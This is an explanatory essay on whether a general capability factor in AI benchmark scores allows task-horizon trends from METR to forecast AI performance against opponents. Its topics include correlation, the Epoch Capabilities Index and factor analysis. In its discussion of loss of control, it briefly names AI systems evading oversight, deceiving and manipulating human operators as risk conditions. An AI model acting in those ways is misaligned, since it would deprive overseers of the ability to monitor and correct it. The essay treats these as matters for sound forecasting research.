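# Whether a General Capability Factor Lets Task-Horizon Trends Predict Adversarial Performance

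## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that score well on one test usually score well on others. Researchers describe this pattern with a *general capability factor*, a single quantity they infer from how models' scores on different tests rise and fall together. The length of the tasks that models can finish has also grown exponentially. Some readers of these trends reason that if one underlying capability drives all the scores, the growth in task length should also forecast how well AI systems will do against human or software opponents, such as the defenders of a computer network, the other side in a negotiation or a rival player in a game. However, almost all the measurements behind the trend come from tasks without an opponent, so extending it to contested tasks needs a separate argument.

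### Benchmarks, correlation and the share of variance explained

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as the percentage of programming problems a model solves. Most benchmarks consist of *fixed tasks*, whose difficulty does not depend on what the model does. An equation, for example, does not get harder when a model finds a good way to solve it. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes how models soon "saturate" a test by learning to ace it, after which someone writes a harder one whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones.

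A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If four models scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and 30, 35, 65 and 70 on a coding test, the correlation would be about 0.95. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between their scores differ. The correlation would be exactly 1 if the coding scores rose in a straight line with the mathematics scores, and close to 0 if a model's mathematics score didn't help predict its coding score.

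R squared, the share of variance explained, measures how much the mathematics scores improve guesses of the coding scores. Without any information about the four models, the best guess for each is the average coding score, 50. Those guesses miss by 20, 15, 15 and 20 points, and the squared misses add up to 1,250. With the mathematics scores, the best straight line through the data gives guesses of 27.5, 42.5, 57.5 and 72.5, and the squared misses add up to only 125. That is a 90% reduction, so R squared is 0.90, which is also the correlation multiplied by itself. The line still misses two of the four models by 7.5 points each, so a high R squared across a group doesn't rule out sizeable errors for individual members.

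The task-horizon trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The study tested models from 2019 to 2025 on about 170 tasks, mostly in software. Models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. The logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for a task accounted for roughly 80% of the variance in how often models succeeded at it.

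### What a task horizon measures and what it leaves out

A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

Kwa and colleagues found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes their chart as an obsession among researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers. The critic Nathan Witkin says many who share it mean to suggest that AI may soon replace knowledge workers or endanger humanity, but argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about either prospect. Kwa and colleagues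 are more careful than many of their readers, but they too draw a link to danger. They chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because they could not rule out that a system at that level could do catastrophic harm.

Opponents are relevant because of the risk of *loss of control*, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. A report on Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page points out that some definitions require only the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The legal blog Inside Privacy, in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists the abilities to evade oversight and to execute long-term plans among the conditions under which loss of control may occur. Task horizons measure something at least close to the ability to execute long plans, but evading oversight involves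 an opponent who may change how they monitor the system after the first suspicious sign. The same is true of several warning signs proposed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, including deception and the manipulation of human operators.

METR's tasks contain very little of this. Kwa and colleagues state that none of them involves interacting with other autonomous agents. They expect that competing with other agents would make tasks harder, because the model would have to plan strategically, react in real time and predict what another complex agent will do. Few of the tasks punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder in a chess game can greatly reduce the chance of winning. Five tasks ask for code that is robust to an adversary, but a model can write such code without facing an adversary that reacts to it, and five tasks out of about 170 can hardly affect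 the trend. In a later note on the method's limits, METR (2026) adds that no task involves a multi-turn exchange with a human.

METR widened its measurements in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Both tasks test judgement, which was a gap in the older data, but neither involves an opponent.

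METR treats the link to loss of control as unfinished work. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it committed to developing better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control and to better understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities.

### The argument in four premises

Writers who move from the trend to conclusions about opponents seldom spell out every step. Laid out in full, the inference runs as follows.

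1. Scores on different benchmarks mostly reflect one general capability factor.
2. Task horizons rise and fall with that factor.
3. Adversarial performance, meaning success at a goal that another capable party is trying to prevent or is competing for, rises and falls with it too.
4. These links will hold for future models.

Therefore, the trend in task horizons predicts adversarial performance.

The claim about a single factor has the most data behind it. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that this score closely matches models' results on the individual benchmarks, whereas it would be a poor guide to them if the benchmarks were mostly unrelated. Benchmark scores have not always been so closely related,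 though. Second Thoughts points out that speech recognition scores in 2013 could not have been used to foresee the rapid gains in reading comprehension after 2016.

A link between task horizons and the general capability factor is somewhat plausible, because METR's tasks require coding and reasoning, which many benchmarks also test. Epoch AI's general capability component gives its largest weights to benchmarks of science questions, coding and competition mathematics. But a strong common factor among such tests does not show how much of a model's success against a resisting opponent the factor would explain, which has to be measured in contests.

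Kwa and colleagues make a version of this step for future models in a footnote. They acknowledge that they measured only software and research tasks, but write that "given past correlations in different areas of AI performance" a system with a one-month horizon may be significantly capable in general. They are right to hedge, because a correlation among past models depends partly on how developers trained them and could weaken if developers began to put much more effort into some abilities than others.

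Even if every premise is roughly true, the conclusion can be weak, because correlations lose strength along a chain. Suppose that horizons correlate with the factor at 0.9 and adversarial performance correlates with it at 0.5. If the factor is the only thing the two have in common, the correlation between them is the product, 0.45, and R squared is about 0.20. Horizons would then explain a fifth of the variance in adversarial performance. If other influences connect the two, the correlation can be higher or lower, within limits. Writing *a* for the first link and *b* for the second, it must lie between

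*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If one measure correlates with the factor at 0.9 and the other at 0.5, the correlation between the two measures can be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83. If both correlate with the factor at 0.7, which would look respectable on a chart, the range is roughly zero to one. The argument therefore has to specify how strongly each measure correlates with the factor, because "rises and falls with the factor" is too loose.

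### What "predict" can mean

The conclusion also depends on what "predict" means, and people who disagree about it may have different claims in mind. The weakest claim is that, among today's models, those with longer horizons do better against opponents. A stronger claim is that adversarial performance grows by a known amount each time horizons double. The strongest is that horizon trends can be used to forecast when an AI system will beat a given human opponent.

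An invented example shows how much task horizon and adversarial performance can differ. Four models come out six months apart, with task horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They play a competitive game against a human professional, and a chess-style rating system puts them at 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500 points. Equal ratings mean an even match. The professional is rated 2000, so the latest model is 500 points behind and can expect to win about one game in twenty.

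Horizons rank these models perfectly, and someone who has also seen the ratings can tell that each doubling of the horizon brings 100 points. Suppose a forecaster has only the horizons. The professional prepares for a match for about 16 hours, so the forecaster treats winning as a 16-hour task and expects an even match at the next release, six months away. But the newest model is 500 points behind the professional, so an even match takes five more releases, or two and a half years, and by then the horizon is 256 hours. If the professional also improves by 50 points every six months, the gap closes half as fast and the wait grows to five years, though the horizons still rank the models correctly.

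Something similar happens between kinds of work that have no opponent. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a website through its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, yet they grew at similar rates. That gap is five to seven doublings, so at seven months per doubling, applying the software horizon to computer use would have given predictions three to four years too early, even with the rate about right. Growth rates can also differ between domains. Tesla's self-driving system improved by around 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

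Dates are also the hardest thing to estimate from the METR data. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy or hard shifts the estimates for all models together and leaves the slope largely unchanged. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings. The horizon needed to beat a particular opponent is a further uncertainty.

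The slope is hard to interpret because it is expressed in human time, which is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks and shows that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling from 5 to 10 minutes may therefore represent a different gain in ability from a doubling from 5 to 10 hours. This does not affect rankings, but it matters for converting doublings into progress against an opponent.

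In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam compares forecasts of this kind with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that extrapolations of the METR trend from Epoch Capabilities Index scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can accomplish. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Real research work is messier than METR's tasks, so his comparison does not refute the trend on those tasks. But the forecasts missed both the level and the rate of growth even though the staff using the AI wanted it to succeed.

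## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general factor

The argument's first premise is that scores on different benchmarks mostly reflect one general capability factor. To test this, researchers take a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and commonly extract the factor in one of two ways. In principal component analysis, they find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability number and estimates the numbers that best reproduce the scores. Depending on the method and the data, one factor accounts for about half to more than 90% of the variation between models.

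### Extracting a principal component

The analyst first subtracts each benchmark's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of 1, so four benchmarks have a total variance of 4. Next, the analyst finds the four weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation table.

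Suppose four benchmarks all have a correlation of 0.7 with one another. Because the correlations are equal, the first principal component gives each benchmark the same weight, 0.5. The variance of this component, called the first eigenvalue, is 0.5 × 0.5 times the sum of the sixteen entries in the correlation table. Four entries are 1, because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself, and the other twelve are 0.7, so the first eigenvalue is 0.25 × (4 + 8.4) = 3.1. This is 77.5% of the total variance of 4, and the other three components account for 7.5% each. Each benchmark's loading, meaning its correlation with the first component, is 0.5 × √3.1, or about 0.88.

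If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which depends on how many benchmarks the analyst includes. With a correlation of 0.7, the share is 85% for two benchmarks, 77.5% for four and 71.5% for twenty. Even if four benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would account for 25%. A high share is therefore weaker evidence for a general factor when it comes from four or five benchmarks than when it comes from twenty.

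Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test, including random error, and estimates only what the tests have in common. In the example, a factor with a loading of 0.84 on each benchmark would reproduce all the correlations, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. That factor explains 70% of the variance, while the principal component explains 77.5% in the same data.

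### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and for AI models most of the table is empty. Developers stop reporting benchmarks that their models have saturated, and few people run old models on new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the table. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

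The ECI's formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when its input is zero, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

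Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the input to σ is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁰·⁹⁶⁶), or 72%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

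Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a single scale. For example, an old benchmark might have a difficulty of 120 and a new one an unknown difficulty, both with a slope of 0.1. Model A was tested only on the old benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 120. Model B was tested on both. It scored 73% on the old one, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, or 130. It scored 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability, or 140. Model C was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 140. The 20-point gap between A and C depends entirely on B's scores, because A and C have no test in common. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using many such links.

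The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The links depend on the assumption that one number describes a model on every benchmark. If B's developer had trained B especially hard for the new benchmark, B's score would make that benchmark look easier than it is, and C's estimated capability would be too low. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities and chose it for simplicity. Their fitted numbers reproduced the actual scores with an average R squared of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One factor thus summarizes the scores fairly well, but they fitted the model to these same scores, so this doesn't show how well the index would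 predict a benchmark outside it. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

Epoch AI has since changed the method. Ho and colleagues chose the numbers that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores. The new version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best guess. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main benefit. Epoch AI now publishes each model's average value with a 90% interval, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark distinguishes well between models.

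Under the formula, no finite capability produces a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% would by itself place a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would place it 46 points above. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters.

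According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. The original 38 included GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) and GeoBench (images as well as text). On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

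A model with a higher overall ECI can still rank lower in a particular domain. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On Epoch AI's separate domain indices, Astra had 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but they can determine which of two leading models ranks higher.

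### Estimates from collections of benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Base models are trained to predict text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. The benchmarks ranged from general knowledge and common sense to programming and languages other than English. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues called the first component general capability because it was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Assistants such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave similar results.

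They then used the components to make predictions. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error to the computing power used to train it. Within one family, such as the small, medium and large versions of Meta's Llama 2, the logarithm of the error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. But families usually have only three to five sizes, and a line fitted to one family doesn't fit another, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability.

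Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing computing power with the components. They call the result an observational scaling law, since it uses the published scores of existing models and requires no training. For each model, they calculated its position *S* on the main components from its ordinary benchmark scores. They then fitted the equation

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *βS* + *α*,

where *p* is the model's success rate on some harder task, and *β* and *α* are numbers estimated from the data. (This *α* has nothing to do with the slope in the ECI.) The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, whereas a success rate has to stay between 0 and 1. Within most families, a model's position on the first component also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, with an R squared above 0.9.

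The equation can make an apparently sudden jump predictable. Suppose three models sit at equal steps along the first component and succeed on a task 5%, 12% and 27% of the time. Their log-odds are about −3, −2 and −1, so a model one step further along should have log-odds of 0, or a success rate of 50%. The log-odds rise by the same amount at each step, though the success rates alone might suggest that progress is accelerating. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in large models followed this pattern and could be predicted from models weaker than the smallest Llama 2.

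Ruan and colleagues also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models as agents on more complex tasks. They describe the prediction as precise. Predicting a strong model from weaker ones is a harder test than fitting a line through all of them, so this is good evidence that benchmark scores carry information about other abilities. It is weaker evidence for a single factor, because their equation allowed several components and they found that programming ability drove agent performance. A forecaster using only the first component would have lost some of the relevant information.

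Ruan and colleagues cite two other early studies of benchmark scores. In Ilić's study, a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards. Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% of the variation on a third benchmark collection. The largest study, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), used factor analysis on 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that they found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance.

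Epoch AI measured rank correlations between benchmarks, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. It chose them because many scores flatten out as they approach 100%. The analysis covered 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers), and every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

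The drop from 0.79 to 0.68 is small, which supports the idea of a broad factor. If benchmarks in different categories shared only one factor, a correlation of 0.68 would imply a loading of about 0.82 (the square root of 0.68) for a typical benchmark, and the factor would explain about two thirds of its variance. A single benchmark predicts another much less well. With an R squared of about 0.46 (0.68 squared), the order of models on a mathematics benchmark explains less than half of the variation in their order on, say, a coding benchmark.

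Epoch AI's essay on general capability and "Claudiness" reports its own component analysis, in which the first component explains about half the variance. That is less than the 75% it would explain if every pair of 15 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73. The requirement that every pair of benchmarks share at least five models may explain part of the difference, because it excludes benchmarks that few models have taken.

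### Changes in the factor over time

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science. Across those 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so no single test dominated.

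Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance up to February 2023, 92% from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length before answering had begun to appear. He interprets this as a rise and fall of the general factor. He thinks developers first took the same approach of building ever larger models and later began to specialize.

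The 64% comes from a period with only four models, and the earlier periods have three, eight and seven. With so few models, the first component must hold a large share whatever the benchmarks measure. Three models, for example, give three points, which always lie on a plane, so two components account for all the variation and the first holds at least half. Krakauer tested for this effect by shuffling the scores within each benchmark, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. In the period with seven models, the first component still held 64% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. A share of 64% from four models is therefore compatible with no common factor, and it is too uncertain to show that the factor became weaker. Krakauer calls the result descriptive and says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

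The earlier drop has more support. Across all five core benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which had seven models each. In both periods, the share was far above what shuffled scores produced. One or two unusual models could still have caused much of the fall.

Krakauer emphasizes most that the weights of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees when he added the model DeepSeek V3. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights are almost the same, and a ranking of models by the first component would barely change. Leaving out any one of the 22 models with scores on four of the benchmarks shifted the direction by less than 0.2 degrees. The weights of the general factor look more stable than his paper's title suggests, at least for these benchmarks.

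### Why the estimates differ

Krakauer writes that the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in batteries of human intelligence tests. Most estimates for AI models are higher.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Krakauer, core benchmarks | 19 | 5 | 90% |
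| Krakauer, release date removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, one more benchmark | 9 | 6 | 62% |
| Epoch AI's component analysis | not given here | not given here | about half |
| Human test batteries | – | – | 40–60% |

Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on the period the models cover. If children aged 4 to 16 took the same vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing tests, scores on the different tests would be very highly correlated, because older children do better at everything. Test designers avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Most AI studies mix models released years apart, and in Krakauer's data the release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each core benchmark. When he removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. This adjustment makes the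 comparison with human test batteries fairer, and the factor in AI models remains strong.

Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in Epoch AI's collection, covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to vary between tests. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate differently with the rest simply because people ran them on models from different years.

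The first component's share of the variance also depends on which benchmarks are included. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, to his five core benchmarks, the first component explained only 62% of the variance. MMLU-Pro's correlation with HumanEval, the programming benchmark, was just 0.04. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so the change in the sample may account for some of the drop. But a 90% share that depends so much on the choice of tests is a weak basis for claims about abilities in general.

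Saturation can also weaken the factor. Once the leading models all score above 90%, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, and noise on one benchmark doesn't correlate with noise on another. Several of the benchmarks Krakauer used over time were close to that point by late 2024. Some of the decline he found could therefore come from tests that no longer separate the models, even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before.

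Missing scores are another problem. Krakauer had 42% of the possible scores and kept only models with a complete set, which left few recent ones because developers of new models often don't report old benchmarks. Analysts who keep incomplete models must fill the gaps. Using each benchmark's average score weakens the correlations, while using values predicted from the main components strengthens the pattern they are trying to measure. The choice hardly affected Ruan and colleagues' results, since less than 1% of their scores were missing, but it could change the result considerably for a table as sparse as the one behind the ECI.

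Some of these effects raise the percentage and others lower it, so no single figure is correct. The 66% that Ilić and Gignac found is probably the best single estimate because their sample is by far the largest, though they used older models. Krakauer's 77% without the time trend is consistent with it, since he used fewer benchmarks and a method that counts more of the variance. In forecasts, the factor will probably explain about two thirds to three quarters of the variation on benchmarks similar to those already in the set.

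### Whether the factor is a capability

A component that accounts for two thirds of the variance is still only a summary of scores. Krakauer borrows a distinction psychologists make in studying human intelligence, between correlations among tests and the claim that a single mental capacity causes them. Evidence for the correlations is strong in both humans and AI models, but evidence for a single cause is much weaker. Component analysis cannot provide that evidence because different causes can produce the same correlations.

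Social scientists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what its designers want it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, applies this idea to benchmarks. An AI system's score on a set of mathematics questions matters to users only as evidence of whether it can do mathematics. The score can mislead if the questions were in the training data or the answer key contains errors. Even changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's results.

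Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of errors specific to one test, such as a mislabelled answer, but not of errors that push scores on many tests in the same direction. If a developer trains a model on questions resembling all the popular benchmarks, its scores will rise on all of them, and the analysis will count this as general capability. Epoch AI accepts that the ECI can overestimate models for this reason and notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively.

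Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size, the number of adjustable parameters. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a method that extracts whatever the benchmarks have most in common will tend to extract size. The factor would then mostly measure how big a model is, which is already known from its parameter count.

To separate the two, Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several distinct capabilities, and those capabilities, with some measurement error, determine its scores. He fitted it to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, on the tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. It gave a simpler description of the data than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately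 than the method of Ruan and colleagues did.

His results show that the same scores can support either one dominant factor or several capabilities that all grow with model size. They may apply less well to the leading commercial models. A public leaderboard includes very small and very large models, which makes size an unusually good predictor. The developers of most leading systems do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot repeat his analysis on them. Size also explains less about models that improve through longer reasoning or better training without becoming larger.

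According to Krakauer's summary, Ilić and Gignac concluded that benchmarks justify describing AI models in terms of achievement, meaning what they have learned, but not intelligence. They compared the general factor to crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This conclusion may be out of date, because they studied models from 2024 or earlier and newer models have made large gains on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. Whether those gains belong to the same factor as knowledge depends on how closely scores on those puzzles correlate with scores on older benchmarks.

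The factor also depends on which benchmarks people include. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings, in which models get points by beating other models, because the ECI's formula requires scores between 0 and 1. It also keeps many of its cyber benchmarks out of the general index and uses them in a separate Cyber ECI. These choices are reasonable for an index of general capability, but they leave the ECI with little information about contests.

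## Why one factor appears and what it says about untested abilities

The general capability factor explains about two thirds of the variation on familiar benchmarks, but it could explain much more or much less of the variation in an ability that no benchmark covers. Existing benchmarks barely cover success against a capable opponent. How much of an untested ability the factor explains depends on why the factor appears, and several explanations that fit the existing scores about equally well lead to different predictions.

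### One ability, many abilities or overlapping skills

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once. Scores rise together in both worlds, so the benchmark tables look roughly the same.

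The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but couldn't do anything else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text beat specialized programs on many language tasks. AlphaGo is especially relevant because Go is a contest, and it shows that a system can be strong against opponents without any general capability. Anyone who forecasts adversarial performance from task horizons has to rule out the reverse case, in which a model has great general capability but is weak against opponents.

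Psychologists had a similar dispute a century ago. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he explained this by a single general intelligence. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations could arise without one. In his sampling theory, the mind contains very many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

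Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills and each test score is the sum of 700 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then have about 490 skills in common (70% of 700), so their correlation is about 490/700, or 0.7. A single factor with a loading of 0.84 on every test would produce the same correlations. Nobody can tell from the correlations alone whether Spearman or Thomson is right.

The explanations lead to different predictions about an ability that nobody has trained or tested, such as bluffing in an unfamiliar kind of negotiation. In the deep world, a model's ECI would predict its bluffing skill about as well as it predicts an ordinary benchmark score, and each generation of models would bluff better than the last. In the contingent world, ECI would not predict bluffing skill, and models would improve at it only once a developer worked on it.

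Under Thomson's theory, how well the general factor predicts an untested ability depends on how many skills that ability shares with the tests. If bluffing draws on 350 of the 1,000 skills and on another 350 that no benchmark requires, it shares about 245 skills with an ordinary test. Its correlation with that test is then 0.35 instead of 0.7, and its loading on the general factor is 0.42 instead of 0.84. The factor therefore explains 17.5% of the variance in bluffing, compared with 70% for an ordinary test.

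The explanations also differ on what sustains progress. Epoch AI points out that in the contingent world, developers must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only while they have the money and data to work on everything. Adversarial performance would then depend on whether developers chose to spend on it. Epoch AI sees some support for this view in developers' heavy investment in specialized training data, including practice environments for particular industries, but accepts that training in such environments might also improve other abilities.

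### How release dates create a factor

Release dates can produce a strong factor even when the abilities have nothing in common. Suppose developers improve translation and geometry through separate work, and both improve steadily. Across a large group of models, differences in release date give the scores on each test a standard deviation of 12 points. Each model also has quirks worth about 5 points on each test, and its quirks in translation are unrelated to its quirks in geometry.

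Variances add, so the total variance on each test is 12² + 5² = 169. The two tests share only the 144 that comes from release dates, so their correlation is 144/169, or 0.85. With ten unrelated tests of this kind, the first principal component would explain 87% of the variance.

The correlation shrinks when the models are closer together. For a group with a narrower range of scores on one of the tests, the expected correlation is

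*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Here *r* is the correlation among all models, and *u* is the standard deviation of the narrower group's scores on that test divided by the standard deviation for all models. Psychologists call this effect range restriction. It occurs in university admissions, for example, where admitted students' exam scores vary less than those of all applicants.

If the correlation among all models is 0.85 and the narrower group has 30% of the original spread, the numerator is 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.7225 + 0.065), or about 0.585. The correlation falls to about 0.44, and the share of variance explained falls from 72% to 19%, although the tests are the same. The formula assumes the two sets of scores have a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level, which is only roughly true of benchmarks.

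The correlation of 0.85 applies when comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model, but a figure closer to 0.44 applies when asking which of this year's leading models would do best against an opponent. A forecaster looking several years ahead can use the higher figure, though in the translation and geometry example the date would predict geometry scores just as well as translation scores would. Epoch AI thinks the spread of release dates also helps explain FrontierMath's high correlations with other benchmarks.

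Release dates are only part of the explanation. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from his five core benchmarks, the average correlation between them was still 0.71, whereas in the invented example it would fall to zero. Something else must connect the scores of models from the same period. It could be a single underlying ability or differences in developers' budgets. A developer with a larger budget than its rivals can improve many separate abilities faster, so its models would lead on most tests even in the contingent world. Removing the effect of release dates therefore doesn't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one.

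### Differences between developers

Some benchmarks in the ECI follow the factor much less closely than others. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between the index and each of 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46, so the index explains only about a fifth of the variation in how models rank on that benchmark. These correlations are also somewhat inflated because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks, which would not be true of a new test of an unfamiliar ability.

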